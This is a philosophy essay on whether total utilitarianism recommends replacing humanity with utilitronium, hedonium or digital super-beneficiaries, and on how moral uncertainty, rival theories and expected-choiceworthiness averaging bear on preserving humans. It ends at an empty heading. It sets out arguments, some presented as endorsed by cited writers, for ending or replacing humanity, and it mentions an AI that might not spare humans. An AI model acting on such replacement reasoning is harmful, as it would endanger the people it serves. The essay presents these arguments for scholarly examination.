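# Moral uncertainty and option value as reasons to preserve humanity before maximizing welfare

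## Why maximizing welfare could mean replacing humanity

Total utilitarianism is the moral theory that we have a duty to maximize the total welfare of everyone who ever exists, human or not. It includes the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains. Welfare means whatever makes a life go well for the one who lives it, and suffering counts as a negative amount.

Philosophers developed the theory with existing societies in mind. The transhumanist writer David Pearce (2019) remarks in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* that it began as an ethic for legislators. A legislator who wants to increase total welfare funds hospitals, for example. But the goal of maximizing total welfare isn't specific to humans. The matter and energy that keep people alive could be used for other things, and a civilization with far better technology than ours might find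 uses that yield much more welfare. The theory then seems to recommend ending humanity and replacing it with beings or matter that produce more welfare from the same resources.

Hardly anyone finds this conclusion attractive, and many people take it as a reason to reject total utilitarianism. But people can reject a theory without being certain that it is false. Someone who thinks total utilitarianism might be true, or even that it probably is, still has to decide what to do about humanity. Two well-known arguments for preserving humanity start from that uncertainty.

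### Utilitronium and hedonium

Utilitronium is matter arranged to produce the most welfare per unit of resources. The word is modeled on "computronium", an older name for matter arranged to do the most computing. If welfare is pleasure, utilitronium is also called hedonium.

It is unclear who coined "utilitronium". The earliest dated record found so far is a wiki page on the discussion site LessWrong (2010), which a user created on 7 June with a note that the idea had come up in some of the site's comments. That first version linked to a page for "utilitronium shockwave", so the longer phrase was also in use by then. The wiki defined utilitronium more broadly than philosophers do, as matter that best serves any given goal, so paperclips would count as utilitronium for a machine whose only goal is paperclips.

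Writers on the subject tend to connect the shockwave with Pearce, whose dated uses of the phrase are later. The Facebook posts in Pearce's *Social Media Pre-2014* (2013) are from 2012 and 2013. The idea appears earlier in a diary entry on Pearce's website, HedWeb's *DP Drug Regimen* (2008), which speculates that "blissful computronium" may be the ultimate destiny of the cosmos. Pearce may well have used the phrase before 2010, but these dates do not establish that.

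The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Hedonium* credits the word to the researcher Carl Shulman. His *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) introduces the word and defines it as computronium optimized for the most pleasure per unit of energy. LessWrong's page on hedonium used to call the substance "orgasmium", a name in use on the site by January 2011.

Pearce's "shockwave" consists of self-replicating probes that spread at nearly the speed of light and convert the matter they reach, first across our galaxy, then the local cluster and supercluster, until the accelerating expansion of the universe puts the rest out of range. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how an AI with pleasure as its only goal might produce it efficiently. The AI could simulate reward circuitry and leave out memory, perception and language. It could also model neurons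 coarsely, look up the results of common computations instead of repeating them, and let many minds share most of their machinery. Each shortcut would produce more pleasure from the same resources, but would make the result less like anything a human would recognize as a life.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for replacement needs five premises.

1. Welfare is the only thing that makes an outcome good.
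2. Welfare adds up across beings.
3. It does not matter who has the welfare, or whether they exist already or would exist only because somebody created them.
4. Humans are not the most efficient way to turn matter and energy into welfare.
5. We ought to bring about the best outcome available to us.

These claims imply that anyone who can replace humans with something that produces welfare more efficiently ought to do so, as long as resources are finite and the switch does not lose more welfare than it gains.

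Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers, for a year. That is 120 months of life instead of one. If every month of life, human or digital, contains one unit of welfare, replacing the human adds 119 units, even after subtracting the one the human loses. The fear and grief of a transition and the risk of a war over it also count, but those harms occur once, while the gain recurs for as long as the energy lasts.

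The unfamiliar step is comparing existing people with beings who do not exist. People usually weigh a life against its absence. Arepo (2009), writing on a utilitarian forum in *Unhappiness pill, in response to Anders Sandberg*, argued that one should instead weigh it against the life of "whoever else would be able to exist in your place" on the same resources. In a 2008 diary, Pearce applies the same idea to the whole species, arguing that using finite matter to bring humans back from the dead would deprive wiser and happier beings of existence, and that ideally the matter in our bodies would become such beings right now.

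The Sun puts out orders of magnitude more energy than life on Earth uses. Shulman's essay concludes that if a galactic civilization spent even a modest part of its resources on hedonium, human and animal life would account for a negligible share of total welfare. A maximizer still could not leave humanity alone, because its duty is to produce the largest possible total, and sparing Earth would reduce that total by one planet's worth of hedonium.

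Some people accept most or all of this conclusion. *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, a post on the EA Forum, treats the shockwave as utilitarianism's ultimate goal and claims that even slightly raising its odds far outweighs almost any other good one could do. The post describes converting *unthinking* matter, which would spare people. But the five premises don't justify that exemption, since human bodies and the fields that feed them are also matter. Shulman and Bostrom do not endorse simple utilitarianism, but they describe its implications without the exemption. If the world already contained beings who gain far more from resources than humans do, simple utilitarianism would require us to hand everything over to them and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful."

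Replacing humanity is different from humans changing, even drastically, into something else. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom and David Pearce* (Lomeña, 2007), the interviewer asked whether enhancement leads to the extinction of humanity. Bostrom answered that the aim was to give people the option to develop, not to swap them for "superior" people. Pearce asked in return whether a toddler murders herself by growing up. On the total view, whether today's people develop into the better future's inhabitants or are replaced by them matters only through its effect on total welfare.

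Every premise has its opponents, and each of these views blocks the argument, or tries to, at a different place:

- **Pluralism about value** denies that welfare is all that matters, because knowledge, art or the continuation of humanity may be good in itself.
- **The average view** denies that welfare adds up, and ranks outcomes by welfare per being. (This is little help to humans if their replacements would be happier.)
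- **Negative utilitarianism** denies that happiness and suffering belong in one sum, since only suffering counts. Pearce, who holds this view, points out on HedWeb that it creates no obligation to wipe out a blissful civilization for the sake of utilitronium.
- **Person-affecting views** deny that possible beings count as existing people do. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan is that morality concerns "making people happy, not making happy people."
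- **Partiality** denies that it never matters who has the welfare, and allows a community or species to favor its own members.
- **Deontological theories** deny that we must always bring about the best outcome, because some ways of doing so violate rights.

That leaves the claim about efficiency. It is the one premise of the five that is mostly about facts.

### Why humans are unlikely to be the best use of matter

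In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism with the "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from every sacrifice that the theory would require us to sacrifice everyone to it. Derek Parfit replied in 1984 that a single life millions of times better than ours is hard to imagine, but that a large enough number of beings would produce the same result without that difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could produce it either way, through far better individual lives or through greater numbers. Instead of Nozick's pejorative term, they use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and they list nine routes to one.

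A digital mind avoids many of the living costs humans have because it needs no housing or transport and suffers no disease, pollution or biological ageing. The goods it needs are also software, which tends to be cheap. The ratio of 120 to 1 above illustrates this route and is not a forecast.

Computer clocks already tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in a calendar year. Running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, at least until the speeds are well beyond human, so speed alone does not add much experience per chip. But it does increase how much one individual can gain. A rich human soon runs out of ways to turn money into a better life, whereas a digital mind can keep buying more subjective time. Because those gains go to someone who already exists, they count even on person-affecting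 views.

Our pleasures and pains evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce. An animal can lose far more in a few seconds than it can gain, since a fire may end its chance of having more offspring, while a single meal improves that chance only slightly. We would therefore expect natural selection to have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. An engineer would be free to build minds whose pleasures are at least as intense as our worst pains.

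Shulman made much the same argument in 2012, and guessed that the most efficient pleasure and the most efficient pain would require the same energy. A commenter objected that horrific pain is easy to induce and pleasure is hard. Simon Knutsson (2017), in *Reply to Shulman's "Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?"*, also criticized what Shulman wrote about symmetry, but did not dispute that we could produce beings who each feel more pleasure than any human can. The argument for replacement needs only that weaker claim, provided the energy required is not too high. Even if hedonium took ten times as much energy to make as its painful counterpart, it could still yield far more pleasure per unit of energy than a human body.

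Some philosophers hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants. A designer could then build a mind whose preferences are easy to satisfy, such as one that wants there to be at least fourteen stars and would be satisfied for as long as the galaxy lasts. Most people will feel that this conclusion is wrong, and preference theorists often add conditions, for instance that the preference be reasonable or that its owner endorse having it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that designers could probably meet these conditions too. For example, virtual reality could supply close analogues of the love, knowledge and achievement that humans want, using few resources.

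The population that maximizes welfare depends on how welfare scales with the size of a mind. Suppose a mind of size *s* takes *s* units of resources to run and has welfare *s*^*a*. Then *R* units can run *R*/*s* minds, with a total welfare of *R* × *s*^(*a* − 1). If *a* is 0.5, shrinking every mind to a hundredth of its size multiplies the total by ten, and the best population is a vast number of tiny minds. If *a* is 1.5, making every mind a hundred times larger multiplies the total by ten, and the best population is a few enormous ones. Human-sized minds would be best only if welfare per unit of resources peaked at our size, which would be a coincidence. Even then, the human *design* need not be best, since much of our cortex processes high-resolution vision and blind people are no less aware than anyone else.

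The remaining routes are fast copying, more time spent in the pleasant part of the existing range, stronger preferences, and what philosophers call objective goods, such as knowledge, friendship and moral virtue, which on some theories improve a life whether or not one enjoys them. That last route explains why Shulman and Bostrom think super-beneficiaries are possible on most accounts of well-being. Hedonists have to accept that super-beneficiaries are possible because pleasure can be engineered, and preference theorists because preferences can be. People who believe in objective goods have to accept it because a mind could learn more than any human, sustain more and deeper friendships, and never do wrong. Low running costs strengthen the case on almost any account in which digital minds count at all.

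Maximizing welfare could mean replacing humanity even if the ideal is not hedonium, matter arranged uniformly to produce as much pleasure as possible. The AI Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* notes that for complex values, no uniform arrangement of matter is best. If welfare requires more than pleasure, the optimal use of the galaxy might be a brilliant and varied civilization, but it would still not be a human one.

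Shulman and Bostrom argue that the efficiency premise is robust because there are many routes to it and only one has to work. That is true, but the routes could fail together, because nearly all of them assume that a computer can host a mind whose welfare counts, which the paper takes as given. (Preferences that are easy to satisfy are a partial exception, because one can ascribe preferences to a system without settling whether it is conscious.) Pearce doubts that ordinary digital computers will ever support unified consciousness, yet he still takes utilitronium seriously. The 2008 diary discusses growing cultured tissue that consists only of the brain's pleasure centres. So a sceptic about machine consciousness would also have to explain why living tissue could not produce welfare more efficiently than the human body, which evolution never selected for happiness. An account that ties well-being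 to specifically human experience could explain this, but most accounts do not, and the premise looks hard to deny for anyone who has granted the other four.

### Uncertainty about morality

Moral uncertainty is not knowing which moral theory is correct, as distinct from not knowing the facts. Suppose a woman promised her aunt, who has since died, that she would keep the family house. Her brother badly needs his half of what the house would sell for. She knows the price, how much the money would help him, and that nobody else heard the promise. But she does not know whether promises to the dead bind the living, and learning more about the house would not settle that. Her credence in an answer is her degree of belief in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. She might have a credence of 0.6 that the promise binds her and 0.4 that only the welfare of living people matters here.

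Credences in moral theories work the same way. Someone might have a credence of 0.5 in total utilitarianism and divide the other 0.5 among the rival views listed above. Acting only on the most probable theory would ignore half of that person's credence, which seems rash when the act would end the human species.

One reply is to hedge by choosing an option that gives weight to several moral theories according to one's credence in them. This could mean averaging the scores each option gets under the different theories, or imagining a moral parliament in which delegates for each theory bargain and vote. The bargain might leave humans a share of the cosmos, as in Bostrom's suggestion that they keep the Milky Way. But hedging does not necessarily favor humans. Shulman and Bostrom observe that, under some ways of handling moral uncertainty, we should spend everything on super-beneficiaries even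 if we think that is probably *not* the best use of resources, though they find it more plausible that we should set something aside for existing people. The other reply is to wait. Extinction is irreversible and our moral knowledge is poor, so humanity should stay alive and study the question before anyone does anything final. Waiting would delay the settlement of space and forgo the welfare that could have been created in the meantime. The woman with the house could likewise hedge by selling it to her brother at a discount, or wait by letting it for a year while she thinks.

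Both replies depend on doubt about the total view, and that doubt may shrink. People might find better arguments for the view, or its believers might come to outnumber everyone else. It therefore matters what happens under each device as credence in the total view rises from 0.5 to 0.99 and beyond. A device *protects* humanity if humans survive even when that credence becomes very high, and only *postpones* replacement if they survive just until then. Renting out the house for a year postpones the sale, because the woman will sell if she ends the year convinced that promises to the dead have no moral force. If she had put the house in a trust that she could not undo, it would stay in the family whatever she came to believe.

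Delay could still be very valuable, since it might last millions of years and include trillions of good human lives. The test does not extend to a credence of exactly 1, at which no moral uncertainty would remain to appeal to.

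## What other moral theories ask for on humanity's behalf

Someone who doubts total utilitarianism has reason to preserve humanity as a hedge only if another theory she finds credible gives reasons against losing humanity. Several do, but an arrangement that is acceptable under some of them would be a catastrophe under others. Three cases show these differences. In each, most of the reachable universe is used to produce welfare as efficiently as possible, and only the fate of humans varies.

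1. *Painless killing.* Everyone dies tonight without fear or pain, and beings or matter that produce more welfare take over Earth.
2. *The last generation.* Everyone now alive has a full and happy life, but nobody has any more children. Replacement begins when the last person dies.
3. *The small population.* Humans live on in modest numbers on Earth, generation after generation, and get nothing beyond it.

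In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen reviews many of the theories that bear on such cases. Some of them support human survival less than they first appear to.

### Views that protect living people

Person-affecting views differ over which people count. Presentism counts only people alive when we choose. Necessitarianism counts everyone who will exist whichever option we choose, so it can include people not yet born.

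The argument for both views is that an outcome can hardly be worse if there is nobody for whom it is worse. A couple who decide against a third child have not deprived anyone of a life, whereas a woman who dies tonight, even painlessly, loses the decades she would otherwise have had. Painless killing is therefore objectionable on both views, but a last generation is not, as long as its members don't mind being the last, because people who never exist don't count. The small population is acceptable for the same reason.

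These views don't favor humans as such. Once digital minds exist, their welfare counts too, and on any version that adds up welfare, the super-beneficiaries that Shulman and Bostrom describe could outweigh living humans.

Person-affecting views also have trouble with the future. Suppose a government could start an unstoppable machine that will painlessly kill everyone in two hundred years. Barring great advances in medicine, nobody alive today will still be alive then, so presentism implies that starting it is not wrong. Necessitarianism counts the victims if the machine is secret and changes nothing else until it goes off, because the same people will be born with or without it. But a public plan would affect where people live, whom they marry and when they conceive. After a few generations, almost nobody alive would also have existed without the plan, so necessitarianism would count almost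 none of the victims. Parfit named this the non-identity problem. The same reasoning would excuse a generation that ruined the climate for its own comfort, which most people find hard to accept.

A right not to be killed protects living people without relying on a sum of welfare. Its best support comes from cases like the surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think she must not, because saving the five doesn't compensate the one who dies. Killing all of humanity to make room for happier beings looks like the same wrong on the largest possible scale. But many people who believe in this right think it has a limit. They might accept killing one innocent person to save a million, and if large enough numbers can override the right, a galaxy full of digital minds would seem to override it easily.

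One can resist by distinguishing rescuing people from creating them. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, notes that the killings people find least objectionable are those that prevent something bad, such as putting down an injured animal or shooting someone who is about to commit murder. He doubts that creating new happy beings could justify anything so serious. If he is right, saving enough people might override the right not to be killed, but creating hedonium would not, whatever the amount.

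The right does not forbid a generation from choosing to be the last. If people choose to stop having children, they violate no one's rights. Sterilizing them against their will would violate a different right, but that right belongs to would-be parents and does not oblige them to have children.

Contractualism gives a similar answer. On this theory, an act is wrong if those it affects could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns, 2017) considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize them psychologically. Finneron-Burns argues that a contractualist can appeal only to the last two. The last generation could avoid both if people had come to terms with extinction.

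Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to this argument, which assumes that never existing cannot harm merely possible people. Without that assumption, contractualism might protect possible people as well as living ones. But possible digital people could then make the same complaint as possible humans, and there could be far more of them.

### Views that protect humanity itself

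The philosopher Johann Frick (2017) offers a reason to have successors that does not depend on the number of happy lives. In *On the survival of humanity*, he argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable in itself and not just for what it leads to, and that the appropriate response to something with final value is to sustain it. In Mogensen's summary, humanity has this value because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities.

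This explains, as the total view does not, why many people hope that humanity will last for a very long time but don't think each century should contain as many people as the planet can support. If only the number of happy lives mattered, a billion extra people now would be as good as a billion extra people later. Someone who loves a forest likewise wants it to survive without wanting it to cover the continent. So Frick's view gives us a reason to object to the last generation, however happy its members are, but not to the small population.

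The difficulty comes when one combines this value with the principle of neutrality, the claim that adding a person with a good life makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Neutrality is attractive to anyone who agrees with Narveson's slogan about making people happy. Mogensen illustrates the problem with two people, whose lifetime welfare differs between three outcomes:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
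|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

C is better than B, since the same people exist in both and C has a higher total and perfect equality. By neutrality, C is not better than A, because it only adds a good life. So B is not better than A either, because if it were, C would be better than A too. But B makes Afryea better off than in A, and otherwise only adds a good life. The supposedly neutral addition has cancelled out a real gain. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". In the same way, the billions of good lives that come with human survival might cancel out the final value of humanity, leaving survival no better than extinction.

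Greedy neutrality can also cancel out bad things. Some philosophers have argued that neutrality makes extinction desirable, because future miserable lives would count against going on while happy ones would count for nothing. Mogensen answers that the happy lives may neutralize the miserable ones. A defender of Frick could also appeal to duty and say that we have a reason to sustain something of final value even when the outcome is not better. That reply seems reasonable, but it means giving up the simple claim that extinction would make the world worse.

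In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a more general bias toward keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Suppose a museum could burn a painting by Fra Angelico and get a slightly better one in exchange. A curator who agreed to this would be treating the painting as a container for a certain amount of beauty. Cohen thinks people can value the particular painting, not merely the value in it. They can also value a thing for its special relation to them, as they might a grandmother's chipped teapot. The argument for replacement likewise treats people as containers for welfare.

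Whether Cohen's bias counts against the last generation depends on what we are supposed to conserve. Every human in that case lives a full life, and only humanity ends early. But according to *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what the word refers to, few people, when pressed, think that humanity is simply all living humans. They seem to treat it almost as a corporate entity, distinct from its members. If humanity in that sense is valuable, Cohen's bias favors preserving it.

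However, the bias is not absolute, as a review of Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* points out. One can refuse to swap a painting for a slightly better one and still accept that some gains are large enough to justify a loss, and the gain from converting a planet to utilitronium might be close to the largest possible. Mogensen also doubts that humanity qualifies for conservation. Cohen's attitude applies only to things that are valuable on the whole. This excludes unjust institutions with a few good features, and it might also exclude humanity, because humans have done terrible things to each other and exterminated many other species, a loss that a conservative should regret.

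In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams argues that humans are more important *to us*, and that this is reason enough to favor them. He denies that there is a cosmic point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. When we hear that there are people in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first asking how rational or self-aware they are. Critics call this speciesism, compare it to racism, and would prefer us to care about traits such as rationality. But if they say that those traits matter because we care about them, the same is true of being human. If they say that the traits are simply better, they are relying on the cosmic point of view that Williams rejects.

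Williams then imagines aliens who are wiser and better than we are and who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016), which defends the essay, explains that Williams would justify resisting them by loyalty to one's species, much as members of a culture might resist outsiders who want to absorb it. Peter Singer replied in 2009 that this loyalty is a tribal instinct. He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge would ever find our removal necessary to avoid much greater injustice and misery, but said that if it really were, we should side with what is right. Loyalty is also limited because it gives reasons only to those who share it, so a wise alien, or an AI that did not regard itself as one of us, would have no such reason to spare humans.

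The philosopher Toby Handfield also thinks the main reasons to prolong our species are partial ones, which will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to end up favoring extinction, so our descendants will probably face a conflict between the two.

Who counts as human is also unclear. Julian Savulescu imagines discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, and he concludes that species membership doesn't matter. Grau thinks we would go on regarding them as human, because the ordinary concept is older than biology and doesn't depend on it. If so, loyalty to humanity might extend to digital people who lived and thought as we do, though hardly to hedonium.

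### Protecting people and protecting the species

The table shows which views object to which case, with total utilitarianism for comparison.

| View | Painless killing | The last generation | The small population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Objects | No objection | No objection |
| Necessitarianism | Objects | No objection | No objection |
| Right not to be killed | Objects | No objection | No objection |
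| Contractualism | Objects | Objects only if it causes trauma | No objection |
| Frick's final value | Objects | Objects | No objection |
| Cohen's conservatism | Objects | Objects if humanity itself is worth conserving | No objection if nothing valuable is destroyed |
| Williams's loyalty | Objects | Probably objects | Objects if outsiders impose it |
| Total utilitarianism | Recommends it | Objects to the delay | Objects to the lost welfare |

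Every rival view condemns painless killing, but not every one requires humanity to survive. Someone might have a credence of 0.5 in total utilitarianism and 0.5 in presentism. Letting existing people live out their lives as the last generation would satisfy nearly all of presentism's requirements. Under total utilitarianism, the loss would be about a century's use of Earth, which is trivial next to the billions of years of welfare that follow. This would be a sensible hedge between the two theories, and humanity would still end. Adding a right not to be killed would not change the result.

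Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views about extinction into three categories that fit this difference. Equivalence views hold that anything bad about extinction lies in how it comes about. Further-loss views hold that the end of humanity is an additional loss, and pro-extinctionist views hold that it would be better. Hedging gives a reason to preserve humanity only if one has some credence in a further-loss view, or in a loyalty like the one Williams describes.

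### Views that do not side with humanity

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues for ending our species without committing himself to total utilitarianism. He begins with the principle that we should not make ourselves a little better off if future generations would lose far more, even if our choice also affects who those future people will be. Many people accept this about climate change. Shiller argues that they should then also accept that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when we would lose comparatively little.

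His reason is that neither principle can be about particular people, since our actions affect who will exist. Each has to compare the welfare of one possible generation with that of another. If we can build artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, the second principle favors making them our successors.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humanity could shrink with each generation, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He doesn't claim that having children would be wrong, only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do. His proposal resembles the case of the last generation, and views that protect only living people give no grounds for rejecting it. The argument's weak point is how it measures loss. Shiller considers the transition's effects on living people,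 and treats attachment to humanity as a bias like favoring one's own sex or race. Frick holds that the end of humanity would itself be a serious loss, even if nobody minded.

Suffering-focused views give priority to preventing suffering, and negative utilitarianism is the extreme case. In 1958, R. N. Smart objected that this theory would make it right to kill everyone painlessly, since anyone who lived on would suffer at least a little. Mogensen points out that, strictly speaking, this argument supports ending all beings that can suffer, and human extinction only as part of that. If humans alone went extinct, there might be more wild animals, and nobody would be left to help them. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to avoid the duty to end all sentient life by basing the theory on needs instead of pleasure and pain.

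Knutsson replies that the objection is at least as damaging to traditional utilitarianism, which weighs happiness and suffering equally. In his case "Suboptimal Earth", someone can kill everyone and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines, for a slightly greater total of well-being. "Suboptimal Paradise" is the same except that the victims live in a world with no suffering. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing is right in both cases. Negative utilitarianism forbids it whenever the new beings would suffer more in total than the old ones would have, and gives no reason for it in Suboptimal Paradise.

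Knutsson seems right that traditional utilitarians can't use this objection to show that their own theory is safer for humanity. But negative utilitarianism doesn't reliably support preserving humanity either. Because humans suffer and pure hedonium would not, both theories would favor replacing humanity with hedonium if someone could do it painlessly and without causing suffering elsewhere. Knutsson adds that followers of either theory have strong tactical reasons to compromise with people who want something else.

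Even perfectionism, which values excellence in pursuits such as art, science and sport, could rank the last generation above the small population. Mogensen thinks it is more plausible to average excellence than to add it up. A long, comfortable future that fell below the standard of earlier generations would then lower the average, as a director's weaker late films might diminish a career. He compares preferring the shorter future to Achilles' choice of a short, glorious life over a long, obscure one.

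### How much each view needs

Respecting a right not to be killed takes few resources, because it requires only leaving people and whatever keeps them alive undisturbed. Enclosing the Sun in solar collectors would violate the right if Earth froze as a result. A civilization could meet this demand completely, and the demand would end when the last person with the right died. Contractualism requires little beyond this except some care to avoid trauma.

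Presentism requires good lives for about eight billion people. That would also take only a small share of available resources if extra resources eventually stop improving those lives, but a much larger share if they don't. Someone who could live for a million years, or develop a far larger and happier mind, might benefit from more than a planet's worth of energy. A presentist who wanted to maximize the welfare of the living would then ask for all the energy that could benefit them. Necessitarianism also counts anyone who will be born regardless of our choice, but that is unlikely to change the scale of the resources required.

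Frick's view requires humanity to last, but not necessarily in large numbers. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so leaving Earth to humans would use very little of even one solar system's energy. Arguing from the opposing side, Shiller says that if preserving a species has value in itself, a token number of humans in small communities would probably be enough.

That may be too few, since people need to be numerous and free enough to exercise the capacities that are supposed to make humanity valuable. Frick's demand also has no end date, however many centuries a civilization has already met it. In roughly a billion years the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable, and keeping all of humanity on one planet is risky long before then.

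Cohen's conservatism would protect works of art, ecosystems and perhaps the rings of Saturn, as well as humans. Because Cohen treats future things like present ones, it would also protect a valuable digital civilization once one existed. Turning lifeless rock into hedonium is compatible with most of this. But the view protects particular things, so destroying one of them and creating two better things would not satisfy it.

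Williams's loyalty to humanity doesn't specify how much humans should get. It favors humans where their interests conflict with those of other beings, and they could conflict over a distant galaxy as easily as over Earth. Whether a small population on Earth would be enough depends on what humans turn out to want and whether they had any say in the arrangement.

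## Averaging over moral theories, and why the total view can still win

Someone who gives credence to several of these views needs a way to combine them. One method treats doubt about morality much like doubt about facts. A homeowner deciding whether to buy insurance considers how bad a fire would be and how likely it is. She could likewise score an option under each moral theory she takes seriously, and average the scores with her credences as weights. The average is the option's expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness means the strength of the reasons for choosing something:

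EC(*A*) = *C*₁ × *CW*₁(*A*) + *C*₂ × *CW*₂(*A*) + … + *C*ₙ × *CW*ₙ(*A*)

*C*₁ is her credence in the first theory, and *CW*₁(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of option *A* if that theory is correct. She should choose the option with the highest average.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, support the method with a story about Susan, a doctor who has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she will survive with a disability and gain 50 units of welfare. If Charlotte gets it, she will recover completely and gain 100. If Susan splits it, each patient will gain 49. Susan is sure she should maximize total welfare, but has a credence of 0.5 that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and 0.5 that it counts for nothing.

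| Option | Only human welfare counts | Both count equally | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on both theories, but it still seems the sensible choice because each alternative has an even chance of being seriously wrong. Someone who always acted on the most probable theory would never choose it. A human reserve looks like a similar compromise, because it would sacrifice little welfare and might give humans most of what they need. But whether averaging favors a reserve depends on how one compares the stakes across theories.

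### Putting two theories on one scale

Susan's theories both measure choiceworthiness in units of welfare. Other pairs of theories have no obvious unit in common. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, illustrate the problem with two possible populations:

| | Average welfare | Population size | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| B | 25 | 16 | 400 |

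B is better by 200 on the total view, and A is better by 25 on the average view. For someone with a credence of 0.5 in each, B's advantage seems to be ½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5. But multiplying all of the average view's scores by a million would not change how it ranks populations. A would then be better by 25 million on that view and would have a far higher expected score. Neither theory determines the right multiplier, a difficulty known as the problem of intertheoretic comparison.

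Some philosophers think the problem of putting moral theories on a common scale has no solution. If so, we cannot average over the theories, though bargaining between them does not need a common scale. Others have proposed three kinds of solution.

- **Comparing content.** The total view and presentism agree about the worth of a benefit to someone alive today, and disagree only about whether future people count. So one can give a benefit to a living person the same score on both.
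- **Comparing structure.** One ignores what the theories are about and stretches or shrinks each theory's scores to fit a common pattern, such as the same gap between the best and worst options. This is normalization.
- **A universal scale.** Moral theories already measure value in the same units, so two of them can agree on every ranking and every ratio and still differ in how much is at stake. One then needs a credence in each version.

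The population size at which we match the average and total views makes a great difference. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the total view will determine the answer to almost every real question about population if we match the two in a world with one inhabitant, but the average view will if we match them in a world with 10^100 inhabitants.

### Why large numbers favor the total view

Greaves and Ord show that for large enough populations the total view wins whichever multiplier one picks. They compare theories about which outcomes are better, and leave aside rights and other limits on how we may produce them. Besides the total and average views, they consider presentism, necessitarianism and two variable-value views, on which extra people add less and less value as the population grows.

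Adding one person with a welfare of 10 to a population in which everyone else has 100 is an improvement of 10 on the total view, however many people there are. On the average view it makes things worse, but by less the larger the population is. The average falls by 18 in a population of four and by about a hundred-millionth in a population of eight billion. If both views get equal credence and their numbers are taken at face value, the average view's loss outweighs the total view's gain in the population of four, but not in the population of eight billion. Multiplying the average view's scores by a million only raises the population size at which the total view starts to win.

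Philosophers designed variable-value views to agree with the total view about small populations and with the average view about large ones. Averaging over moral theories does the reverse, so it agrees with the total view about large populations.

Extinction risk produces the same result for a different reason. Suppose people could make themselves slightly better off by doing something that carries a small risk of extinction, meaning that there would be no further generations. Presentism favors taking the risk, since everyone who counts gains. The total gain is a small benefit multiplied by the number of people now alive, however long humanity would otherwise last. On the total view, the expected loss is the probability of extinction multiplied by all the welfare that would have followed, and it has no upper limit. Average welfare can never change by more than the difference between the best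 and worst lives, and variable-value views limit how much value additional people can add. So if the possible future is populous enough, even a tiny credence in the total view is enough to make averaging over the theories favor avoiding the risk.

In the third case, people make a sacrifice to settle other planets. Under presentism and necessitarianism, this is worse than not settling by a fixed amount, while under the total view it is better by an amount that grows with every settlement.

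Greaves and Ord then ask whether realistic numbers are large enough for the total view to win, comparing it with a person-affecting view that gives the same weight to benefits to living people. Suppose humanity can expect another million years, with seven billion new people each century, or 70 trillion in all. If each of the seven billion people now alive gave up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare, the loss would equal seven million lives. If this sacrifice lowered the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000, it would save 700 million lives in expectation. The total view would favor the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposed it, and would win if credence in it were more than about 1% of credence in the person-affecting view.

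In the space settlement example, they imagine 100,000 new planets, about one in a million of those in our galaxy. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years and has a tenth of Earth's population, with half the quality of life. Founding the settlements lowers everyone's quality of life by 10% for a century. The ratio is now 100 million to one. Even ten settlements lasting only a thousand years each would give a ratio of about fifty to one.

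Greaves and Ord find one exception among existing theories, the critical-level view, on which adding a person improves the world only if her welfare is above some threshold, usually a positive one. The stakes on this view also grow without limit, but adding people below the threshold makes the world worse. If someone has credence in both this view and the total view, the two combine. For example, a credence of 0.4 in the total view and 0.1 in a critical-level view with a threshold of 50 has the same effect as a credence of 0.5 in a single critical-level view with a threshold of 10. In large populations, this combined view wins, rather than the total view itself. Greaves and Ord think the difference seldom matters in practice, because people in a long or spacefaring future would probably have lives well above the threshold.

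### From preventing extinction to replacing humanity

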